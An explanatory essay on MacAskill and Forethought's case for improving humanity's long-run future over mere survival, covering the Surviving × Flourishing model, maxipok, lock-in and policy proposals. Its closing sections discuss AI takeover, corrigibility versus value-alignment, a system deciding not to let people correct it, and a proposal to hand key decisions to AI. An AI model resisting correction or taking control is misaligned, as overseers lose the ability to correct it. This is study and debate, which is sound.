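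Concentrated power could prevent trade by excluding the people who hold the correct view. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold it. If ten people chosen at random had all the power, the chance of including such a person would be only about 1%. With a thousand people in power, the chance would be 63%, and with ten thousand, almost 100%. Real rulers are not a random sample, but the example shows why Forethought wants many groups to take part in decisions.

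Sharing power widely does not fully solve the problem either. A majority can ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. A government strong enough to make everyone pay for shared goods is also strong enough to impose such bans, so Forethought's tax proposal needs protections for minorities.

The timing of a bargain also matters. People who negotiated today might happily give up distant galaxies for a comfortable life on Earth. Once they were rich and comfortable, they might want the galaxies too, and the minority in the earlier example would have to offer more for them. People today also do not know what they would value after reflection, which may make them more willing to agree on a fair process. But an early agreement could make a mistake permanent. If the first people to make the important decisions close off the best futures, later generations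 cannot reopen them by agreeing about morality. It is also possible that competition or unusually contagious ideas will shape the future without anyone choosing it.

### MacAskill's revised estimate

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to around 10% after hearing some of these arguments about convergence and trade. After studying them in more depth, he lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

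Such a figure need not describe a typical future. If one possible future in ten were worth 0.75 and the rest were worth almost nothing, the expected value would be about 7.5%. The estimate is a judgement about many arguments at once, and it is especially sensitive to threats. If the other nine futures were each worth −0.1 because people had carried out threats, the expected value would fall to −1.5%.

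## Comparing the gains from survival and from flourishing

If MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% is about right, improving the futures in which humanity survives might do far more good than making survival more certain. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell compare the two with a simple model in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2026). The expected value of the future is

V = Surviving × Flourishing

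Surviving is the probability that nothing before 2100 locks in a future of almost no value, meaning one within 0.001 of the value of extinction. An AI takeover that kept some humans alive but wasted everything else would therefore count as a failure to survive. Flourishing is, as before, the expected value of the future if humanity survives.

MacAskill illustrates the model with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 2 percentage points. Achieving full Flourishing without reducing the risks would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

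A reader of MacAskill's Forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) objected that surviving this century achieves little if humanity goes extinct in a later one. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce both gains by the same proportion. With a 50% chance of a later catastrophe, the gain from survival would be 1 point and the gain from flourishing 36 points, so the ratio would still be 36.

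### When the two gains are equal

In general, removing all risk adds (1 − Surviving) × Flourishing, and full Flourishing adds Surviving × (1 − Flourishing). The two gains are equal when Surviving and Flourishing are equal.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from full Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 80% | 60% | 12 points | 32 points | 2.7 |
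| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
| 50% | 60% | 30 points | 20 points | 0.7 |

Someone with an easygoing view might put Flourishing at 60%. If she thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, she should still see slightly more room for improvement in Flourishing than in Survival. Survival would offer the larger gain only if she expected surviving futures to achieve more than 80% of the possible value on average.

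MacAskill and Trammell consider a range of figures. With Surviving at 65% and Flourishing at 50%, the ratio is 1.9, and with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. Given their uncertainty, they settle on a ratio of roughly 100.

MacAskill warns that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. One commenter on his post thought that anyone who studies in detail how to align advanced AI will put the risk of disaster well above 10%. But if Flourishing is 10%, the risk would have to exceed 90% before survival offered the larger gain. For a pessimist about AI who is optimistic about surviving futures, that threshold is much lower, as the last row of the table shows.

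### The size of a gap and the cost of narrowing it

The ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, and nobody is in a position to choose between those. On the same figures, adding one percentage point to Flourishing does 8 times as much good as adding one point to Surviving. Raising either figure by 1% of its present level does the same amount of good, because the model multiplies the two.

These ratios don't measure what a given amount of money or work would achieve. Suppose a billion dollars could reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, which would add 0.001 to the expected value. To do as much good, the same billion would have to raise Flourishing from 10% to 10.125%. If it could raise Flourishing only to 10.05%, it would be better spent on survival, even though the gap in Flourishing is far larger. The larger gap does leave more to gain, since work on survival can increase the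 expected value by at most a quarter, while work on Flourishing could in principle increase it tenfold.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, and they treat these factors as roughly cancelling out. If Flourishing is also a problem 100 times larger, their guesses imply that extra work on it does 10 to 1,000 times as much good as extra work on survival. Yet they conclude only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". This cautious conclusion is easier to defend than the calculated range, because an error in any of the three guesses could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

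MacAskill and Trammell base their guess about neglect on how much people want to stay alive. Going by the value the United States government places on preventing a death, Americans would be willing to pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies put to their best use. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that people's desire to survive also weakens their case, since it may be easier to warn people about a danger they already want to avoid than to make them care about something new.

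### What kind of world needs saving

The model treats Surviving and Flourishing as separate, but a world at high risk of catastrophe may have other problems too. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, where Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, or a badly run one, where Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, Flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before.

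If we then prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, because 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95. The expected value of the future we have saved is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19, or about 1.9%, not 10%. Removing all the risk would therefore add only 0.4 points instead of 2.

A commenter on MacAskill's post doubted that dangerous worlds are worse in other respects, because competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. A world with a single ruler might be safer but flourish less. MacAskill answered that the past success of competition may be a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. He added that if the world survived only because of our efforts, then nobody else had dealt with the danger, which suggests a badly run world. MacAskill and Trammell also mention another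 reason that more dangerous worlds might flourish more. If computers can be made to think much more efficiently than they do now, an AI takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same hardware. They think this effect is probably weaker, though they call the matter debatable.

Other civilisations could also reduce the value of preventing extinction. If humans died out, aliens might eventually settle the same galaxies. If they used half the resources we would have used, and used them as well as we would, our extinction would lose only half as much value. This doesn't apply to a takeover by AI systems that spread through space and create nothing of value, because they would keep the aliens out.

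### When value depends on very many factors

In August 2025 the researcher Carl Shulman commented on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* with an objection that grants MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that goods multiply. If the value of the future is the product of a great many factors, the future will fall far short of the best, but our improvements will add little value. Whatever we improve, people will still get many other factors wrong, and the future will still be almost worthless. Making such a future ten times better may be easy, but going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible value adds next to nothing.

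Shulman thinks much more is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right, perhaps because wealth, better reasoning and successful bargaining improve every factor together. The most valuable work would then be to prevent a disaster that would spoil one of these worlds, such as a permanent dictatorship with cruel or bizarre aims.

In the toy model of independent random scores, the gain from perfecting one factor depends on how many factors there are. Each factor has an expected score of 0.5, so perfecting one always doubles the future's expected value. That value rises from 0.031 to 0.063 with five factors, but only from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ with a hundred. Even if we perfected ninety of the hundred factors, the expected value would be only about 0.001.

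Now suppose a person is 90% sure that the world is fragile in this way. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the future will instead be worth 0.9 unless a dictator ruins it completely, and in that case the chance of a dictator doing so is 1%. Preventing the dictatorship adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 to the expected value.

| Number of factors in the fragile world | Gain from perfecting one factor | Gain from preventing the dictatorship |
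|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0009 |

So Shulman's objection is decisive with a hundred factors, but not with five. But perfecting a whole factor is very ambitious. If she could raise its expected score only from 0.5 to 0.51, she would gain about 0.0006 with five factors, slightly less than she would gain by preventing the dictatorship.

MacAskill agreed about the case of a hundred factors and suggested that our efforts might do the most good if value is the product of only a few. He also pointed out that we could try to make the difference in worlds where society gets every factor right except one. This helps most if we can see which factor is going wrong. Suppose a perfect future is worth 1 and each of five factors has an even chance of being perfect or ruinous. If we choose one factor in advance and perfect it, we add 1/32 to the expected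 value, because our work makes a difference only if the other four turn out well. If we can wait and repair whichever one fails, we add 5/32. With a hundred factors, waiting makes the gain a hundred times larger, but it is still negligible.

MacAskill also suggested improving all the factors together. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the expected product of a hundred factors would be 1/101, which would raise the future's expected value from practically nothing to about 1%. But nearly all of that 1% comes from futures where every score is close to perfect, which are the futures Shulman wants to protect. MacAskill accepted that improving the factors together might amount to preventing the kind of disaster Shulman described.

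They may still disagree about worlds where good futures are common because an easygoing moral view is correct. MacAskill thinks Shulman's argument works for worlds where things go right because people come to recognise and pursue what is best. But he again rejects the fixed-endpoint rule, on which the best future is worth the same on easygoing and fussy views. If the best future were worth 10,000 times as much on the fussy view, as under the pairwise rule in the earlier example, achieving 0.1% of it would be ten times as good as achieving all of it on the easygoing view. This reply depends on a disputed comparison between moral theories, and it doesn't help in the case with a hundred factors, since 10,000 times 10⁻³⁰ is still almost nothing.

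### Futures worse than extinction

MacAskill and Trammell assume that Flourishing is positive, but it can be negative because it averages over all surviving futures, including any that are worse than extinction. Suppose a surviving future has a 90% chance of being worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of being worth −1. Flourishing is then 0.08. If the chances are 80% and 20% instead, Flourishing is −0.04, and raising Surviving from 80% to 100% lowers the expected value from −0.032 to −0.04.

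In this example, survival is good in expectation if the chance of the terrible future is below one in six. If the terrible future were worth −10, its chance would have to be below about 2%. Most of the value of preventing extinction could therefore depend on unlikely futures that the 10% figure for Flourishing does not show separately.

Preventing a catastrophe can be bad even if Flourishing is positive on average. In a footnote, MacAskill and Trammell explain that the worlds most in need of saving may also be the most likely to contain threats or suffering on a vast scale. If we change their example so that Flourishing is 25% in the well-run world and −5% in the badly run one, the average is still 10%, but the expected value of a world we have just saved is 0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 0.25 = −0.035.

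A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* concluded that promoting Flourishing is the safer choice, because survival is good only if the future is good. The commenter worried about wild animals, most of which may have bad lives, and about digital minds that people create for their own use. MacAskill agreed with the general point and said it was part of why he works on the subject. He thinks wild animals will matter little, because digital minds could use nearly all of the sun's energy, which is about two billion times the amount that reaches the Earth.

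But promoting Flourishing in general is different from carrying out a particular plan to promote it. Another commenter gave the example of rights for digital minds, which might protect them but disempower humans. People who worry about terrible futures therefore need to assess each plan's effects, since a plan can raise the value of the best futures while making the worst ones more likely. Preventing extinction may be one of the more dependable ways to achieve a flourishing future.

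The comparison also depends on how bad the worst futures could be. MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a future in which the whole solar system supports beings who live long lives of excruciating pain. Suppose a new technology would either painlessly end this civilisation before the suffering began or make it ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger civilisation is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this threshold plausible however large the original civilisation is, so they doubt that there is any limit to how bad a future can be. This strengthens the earlier objection that views with a low ceiling may favour extinction.

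A reader of the Forum summary *Against Maxipok* thought that vast numbers of miserable lives were unlikely, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering created deliberately to threaten altruists. But this argument assumes that those who suffer can end their lives. Farm animals can't, and the owners of digital minds could prevent them from switching themselves off.

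### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom recommends that people who want to do good impartially maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok. An existential catastrophe either kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, as a totalitarian regime that never ended would.

The rule works well if outcomes are nearly all-or-nothing. If every future without a catastrophe would be worth about 0.9 whatever we did, reducing the risk of catastrophe would be the only way to improve our prospects. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Under it, possible futures cluster around a value near zero and some high value, and nothing we do could move the future outside those clusters.

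Without this assumption, following the rule can do harm. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Someone following maxipok would accept the government. But if survival without the government is worth 1, accepting it gives an expected value of 0.95 and refusing it gives 0.99. Refusing is better whether Flourishing is 10% or 90%, because both options are multiplied by the same figure. The government would be worth accepting only if the risk it removed were greater than 5%.

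MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons for believing in Dichotomy. One is that any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value may keep improving until it achieves 90%. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was best and not care. Another is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a future without it is practically worthless. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space. If half of the galaxies belonged to people who put them to the best use, the future would be worth at least 0.5, which is in neither cluster.

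A reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that if there were very many groups, their differences would average out. If a thousand equal regions each had an independent 50% chance of being perfect and were otherwise worthless, the total value would nearly always be between 0.45 and 0.55 of the maximum. Almost all surviving futures would then be about equally good, as Dichotomy requires. But if our actions now raised each region's chance to 60%, the total would rise to about 0.6. The reader's argument therefore works only if the average is also hard to change, as the reader thought it would be.

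Someone could also defend maxipok by claiming that the effects of everything except a catastrophe fade over time. But MacAskill and Assadi think a permanent lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves and check that their goals have not changed. Star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them. A commenter doubted that AI systems with fixed goals would stay the same, since new evidence might change what they understood those goals to mean.

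Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that one bad result can't refute maxipok because it is only a rule of thumb, which is what Bostrom himself had called it "at best". Cotton-Barratt thinks it should be judged by how often it is good advice compared with other rules, and he complained that MacAskill and Assadi hadn't shown that their alternative would do better. Another commenter thought maxipok would be easier for rival countries to agree on, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last.

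Cotton-Barratt also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would lose more than 90% of the possible value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, much of the work that MacAskill classes as promoting Flourishing would already be a priority under maxipok.

Changing what counts as a catastrophe can even reverse the ratio of 36. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 70% chance that people permanently settle for a pleasant future worth 0.0005, and a 10% chance of a future worth 0.8. If only extinction counts as a failure to survive, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is about 10%, so Flourishing offers 36 times the gain that Surviving does. But if people would lock in the pleasant future before 2100, MacAskill and Trammell's definition counts it as a catastrophe, because its value is within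 0.001 of extinction's. Surviving is then 10% and Flourishing is 80%, so Surviving offers 36 times the gain, although the possible futures and their probabilities are the same.

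## What work on flourishing consists of and whether it can succeed

To raise Flourishing, people have to find something they can do now that will still make a difference when most of the future takes place. MacAskill calls low tractability (the difficulty of making progress) the strongest argument against this work, and it is why he isn't confident that the work deserves priority over survival. Extinction is permanent, but later generations may repeal a law or abandon a moral reform, and the distant future may then be much the same as if the change had never happened.

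### Whether effects wash out

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill accepts a demanding test. People must be able to influence events that could easily go differently and whose effects will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. How those events turn out must also change how good we should expect the distant future to be.

He doubts that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at about 50%. If both chances are 50%, our part of the universe has a one-in-four chance of staying empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is then worth 75% less than it first seems.

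An AI takeover would probably not leave the universe empty either, because the AI systems would go on to build their own civilisation. Preventing a takeover improves the long-run future only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Anyone who thinks it would be worse already accepts that an event this century can predictably affect how good the future is. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept this about AI takeover but not about, say, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world. One possible reason is that human-directed futures resemble each other much more than they resemble AI-directed ones. MacAskill replies that human-directed futures still probably differ dramatically in value, but someone with an easygoing view need not agree.

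### How a choice could become permanent

The sceptic can find plenty of support in history. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone in England to attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. MacAskill uses the two queens to illustrate how often rulers try to entrench their beliefs, but Elizabeth's reversal also shows how quickly a successor can undo the attempt.

MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove the main causes of such reversals, which are that rulers die, that they can't choose their successors' values, and that the institutions they leave behind drift away from their aims. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

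A government could train an AI system to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, then put the system in charge of the police and the army. The government would store copies in several places in case an enemy destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original and ask it whether its successors were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the aims of the other's AI systems.

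Concentrated power would remove the rivals who might overturn such an arrangement. A small lead in AI could become decisive if AI systems rapidly improved themselves. A dictator could then live indefinitely, or fill the government with copies of himself, and would never have to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to win such power are more likely than most to be sadistic.

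A ruler who could design future citizens to love him might not need to oppress them. The same technology could make values permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once each generation designs the next to share its moral views. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot, for example, might make himself incapable of doubt if he could.

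If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill expects, the first claims on space would last, and people could make those claims early. He estimates that sending small probes to all the stars in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The balance of power when those claims are made could shape the distant future even if nobody intended it to.

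A regime that starts without a permanent hold on power could still last by securing ten years, using them to secure the next twenty, then forty, and so on. If each stage has a 95% chance of success, the regime has about a 42% chance of completing 17 stages, which together last 1.3 million years. If every stage lasted only ten years, with the same chance of success, the regime would have about a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. The argument depends on whether technology lets regimes secure power for longer and longer periods, which past regimes could not do.

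MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, with most of the reduction coming from events other than extinction and AI takeover. Suppose the future will be worth either 1 or 0, with even odds. A reduction of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would put the chance of the good future at either about 79% or about 21%.

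*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds his case for lasting effects surprisingly robust, but says he gives no evidence that they would predictably change the future's expected value. In the example, something that happens between now and 2100 must matter a great deal, because it moves the odds from 50% to 79% or 21%. But the estimate doesn't show whether anyone can recognise in advance which choices lead to 79%. The direction of the effect is easy enough to predict for a sadistic dictatorship, but much harder for a choice between two ways of dividing the galaxies.

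### The proposals and their routes

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists things to do. He warns that he has not examined the ideas deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. Several are meant to delay permanent decisions, and the others are meant to improve decisions that people will make anyway.

To prevent autocracy, MacAskill wants rules that require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would test their systems for secret loyalties and limit access to those systems, even for senior executives. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers. American allies could build data centres and advanced chip factories, so that no single country controlled the most powerful systems. Each measure works by ensuring that a would-be ruler still needs other people's cooperation. MacAskill acknowledges that some of these measures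 could intensify an arms race.

Countries could agree to restrictions on activity in space that begin only when the space economy reaches, for example, 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law or treaty could also include a clause making any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, when hardly anyone expects it to matter.

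A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubted that this could work, because powerful countries and companies could override any treaty. Moorhouse agreed that we shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, but he thinks there are other policy options. In 2026, Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. If it did, American licensing rules might achieve more than a treaty, but they would depend on the United States, which would have the most to gain from relaxing them.

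For other decisions, MacAskill recommends laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them. Governments created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates could be especially useful for the rights of digital minds and the charter of an international AI project, but they protect people only if no member is strong enough to ignore them when the date arrives.

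He also hopes to slow the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Governments could require safety tests for any AI system that helps develop others, or limit the number of new chips and power stations each year. Each country would be tempted to cheat, but he expects rivals to detect cheating soon enough for cooperation to continue. He thinks few leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, since they might lose power as a result.

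Voting methods that record more than each voter's favourite candidate could improve collective decisions, as could AI systems that explain the issues. Existing institutions resist changing their voting method because the change shifts power. For the same reason, a new institution may keep the method it starts with.

MacAskill would like early public discussion of digital minds' economic and political rights as well as their welfare. He expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so the systems may not be able to start the discussion themselves.

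His remaining proposals are to prevent disasters that would kill billions without causing extinction, and to give more influence to responsible people. He warns people to be sceptical if they conclude that they themselves are the most responsible.

Most of these proposals are worthwhile on easygoing views too, though often for different reasons.

| Proposal | Why it matters on an easygoing view | What a fussy view adds |
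|---|---|---|
| Preventing autocracy | A dictator could destroy the freedom that makes common-sense utopia good | People with unusual but correct moral views keep some bargaining power |
| Rules for space | One country could use the solar system's resources to dominate the Earth | Distant galaxies may contain nearly all the possible value |
| Expiry dates | Societies can correct serious mistakes | People have longer to find a narrow target |
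| Slowing AI | Governments have longer to prevent disasters | People have longer to reflect on what is best |
| Better voting and advice | Governments serve people's interests better | Good moral arguments have more influence |
| Rights for digital minds | Cruelty could spoil the future for most of its inhabitants | Contented digital minds might still have far poorer lives than they could |
| Preventing disasters that kill billions | Survivors might lose their wealth and democracy | They might also become less cooperative and less open to moral argument |

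A fussy view affects how highly to prioritize this work more than whether to do it at all. Moorhouse says longtermism seldom determines which topics he works on at Forethought, because the topics he considers could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

### AI character and the latest plans for funding

By 2026 Forethought was giving much more attention to the character of AI systems, meaning how honest, obedient, cooperative or altruistic they are and in what circumstances. Developers already publish documents describing the behaviour they want, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* claims that working out what characters AI systems should have, and getting companies to build them that way, is among the most valuable things people can do today.

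MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that competition and customers constrain these characters only loosely, so outsiders' recommendations can still matter. They also argue that some changes have large benefits and small drawbacks, and that early choices can have lasting effects. A company might lose few customers by making its model admit uncertainty about a moral question, but many more by making it refuse to help them until they had reconsidered their values.

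Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists projects roughly in order of how promising they seem, starting with evaluating AI character. A new independent organisation would test whether models reason honestly, act for the benefit of others and refuse requests when they should. It would publicise failures to meet developers' own standards and press for better ones. This could help on any moral view, because people will rely on AI advice both for ordinary decisions and for decisions about what happens to galaxies.

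Another project is to automate macrostrategy, which is research on the largest questions about humanity's direction. People would build tests of how well AI systems do this research and collect human work to help train them. An easygoing person could welcome this too, if it helped prevent wars and coups.

In October 2026, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed on Forethought's podcast how philanthropists could pay for AI labour while AI was rapidly improving, and why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving to others. These plans concern future spending, but money already pays for human researchers. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, Forethought sought more money to help it hire at least three researchers and support others in the field.

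Forethought's earlier episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* considered whether donors should wait to give. Davidson and MacAskill think a donor who takes advanced AI seriously might expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. At a tenfold return, waiting does more good if a later dollar does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. If there is a 50% chance that the donor can still spend the money in time, the later dollar must do more than a fifth as much good. The money could pay AI researchers to work on defences against biological weapons or on population ethics. MacAskill worries that large-scale philanthropy may require years of real-world learning that AI labour can't speed up. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors.

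### Where this work helps and hinders AI safety

Work on Flourishing and work against AI takeover often use the same means. Strong information security makes it harder for foreign spies to steal an AI system and for an executive to give it secret loyalties. Slower development leaves more time for both kinds of work. Paying AI systems for their work and treating them well might prevent suffering while giving them less reason to seize power.

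Some plans that would make survival more likely could make flourishing less likely. A single project to build advanced AI might avoid a dangerous race, but it could also put one group in charge of the world. Restricting the use of AI might make it harder for misaligned systems to conspire, but it could deprive people of advice they need.

The sharpest conflict concerns AI systems with moral aims of their own. Safety researchers can try to make a system corrigible, so that it accepts correction, or control it so that it can't do harm even if it tries. They can also try to give it good aims, which is called value-alignment. Forethought considers all these approaches useful, but thinks concern for Flourishing makes value-alignment more important. A perfectly obedient AI adviser would help a president carry out a selfish plan, while one with good values might persuade her to reconsider. If AI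 systems did take over, those with good values might leave people a flourishing society on Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of space.

MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and motivated to do whatever is best. He thinks a good method of moral reasoning is easier to aim for than a correct set of moral beliefs, because a slightly faulty method may correct itself, while slightly faulty beliefs are more likely to persist. But he doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable judgements that offend nobody. A system that can change its mind about what is best might also decide that it shouldn't let people correct it.

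We can use the Surviving and Flourishing model to see how much extra risk could be worth taking. If moral aims lowered Surviving from 80% to 70%, Flourishing would have to rise by a seventh to compensate, from 10% to 11.4%, which seems possible. On an easygoing view that starts with Flourishing at 90%, it would have to reach 103%, so the trade could never be worthwhile. Moral aims could also make takeovers less bad. Suppose the extra ten points of risk all come from takeover, which now has a 30% chance. If futures after a takeover were worth 0.03 on average instead of nothing, they would add 0.009 to the expected value, nearly as much as the 0.01 lost when Surviving falls and Flourishing stays at 10%.

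These calculations leave out our obligations to people alive today, whom a takeover might kill. They also assume that an AI can't both have moral aims and be obedient, but a system could argue with its user and still let her switch it off. Such an AI adviser would provide much of the benefit at less risk.

Matthew Adelstein, a blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, would go much further. In September 2026 he told Moorhouse on the podcast that handing the most important decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. They discussed whether people should be able to take back control, and whether people could recognise an AI system that was better than humans at philosophy. Moorhouse doubted that AI systems can become good enough at philosophy by evaluating their own work. If his doubt is justified, an irreversible handover would be an extreme case of the lock-in that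 much of MacAskill's list is meant to prevent.

### Pausing now or later

In April 2026 a participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why MacAskill, who expects surviving futures to achieve so little of their potential, prefers to pause AI development after AI has reached human level rather than immediately. The participant argued that many chances to improve the future come early in the transition to advanced AI, when few people are working on it, and that without a pause those chances will disappear for good. People could use a pause to study how to make AI systems better at philosophy, to make morally motivated systems safer, and to persuade companies to take an interest in both.

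The respondent replied that AI could greatly speed up this kind of work, so a pause might be ten times as useful once AI was capable enough to help. The respondent would choose an international pause in two years over an immediate one, but worried that arguing over dates might make any pause less likely. They supported efforts to bring a pause closer and thought a world about to pause would be better than the actual one.

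If a later pause is ten times as useful as a pause now, waiting is better as long as the chance of getting the later pause is more than a tenth of the chance of getting one now. But this ignores anything that goes permanently wrong in the meantime. Within two years, for example, companies might settle on obedient, flattering advisers, or one country might gain a decisive lead. The tenfold figure is a tentative guess, and it assumes that AI systems will be good at philosophy before they are dangerous.

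The United States might be able to slow down without giving up its lead. In October 2026 Forethought argued that the US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead. This makes slowing down look less damaging to the US position, but it doesn't show that either government would agree to stop.

### Improving society step by step

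Rafael, the reader who wanted society to steer towards better waters instead of a small island, based his objection partly on Moorhouse and MacAskill's own views that moral agreement is unlikely and that threats could destroy much of what trade achieves. He also mentioned Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which discusses cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

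Suppose a society is heading for a future worth 0.1, with some chance of reaching one worth 0.8. A reform would guarantee 0.15 but rule out the better future. The reform is the better choice if the chance of reaching 0.8 is less than about 7%. So a defender of ambitious aims has to show that her plan has a realistic chance of success and does little harm if it fails, as well as that the best futures would be very good. Moorhouse agrees that a plan to concentrate power and hope the ruler chooses well might fail this test.

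Her best answer is that most of the proposals don't aim at any particular ideal. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like and shouldn't commit to a vision of them. He wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, a condition from which it can guide itself towards the best outcomes. Such a society would plausibly face very little existential risk, contain many moral outlooks, and make careful decisions that leave many futures open. Laws that expire and safeguards against coups are steps towards viatopia, and Rafael could support reforms of this kind.

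The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein doubt that even viatopia is a safe aim. In July 2026 they argued on Forethought's podcast that such proposals sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. They think markets and democratic government may already provide most of what people need to govern the far future, and they would rather improve these institutions in small steps. A government that tried to keep every future open might have to stop people from settling space, designing their children or making binding agreements. A defender of viatopia can reply that markets and elections could also make an early mistake permanent, for example by selling the galaxies to whoever was richest at the time. Someone who prefers small steps must therefore still decide which steps are irreversible.
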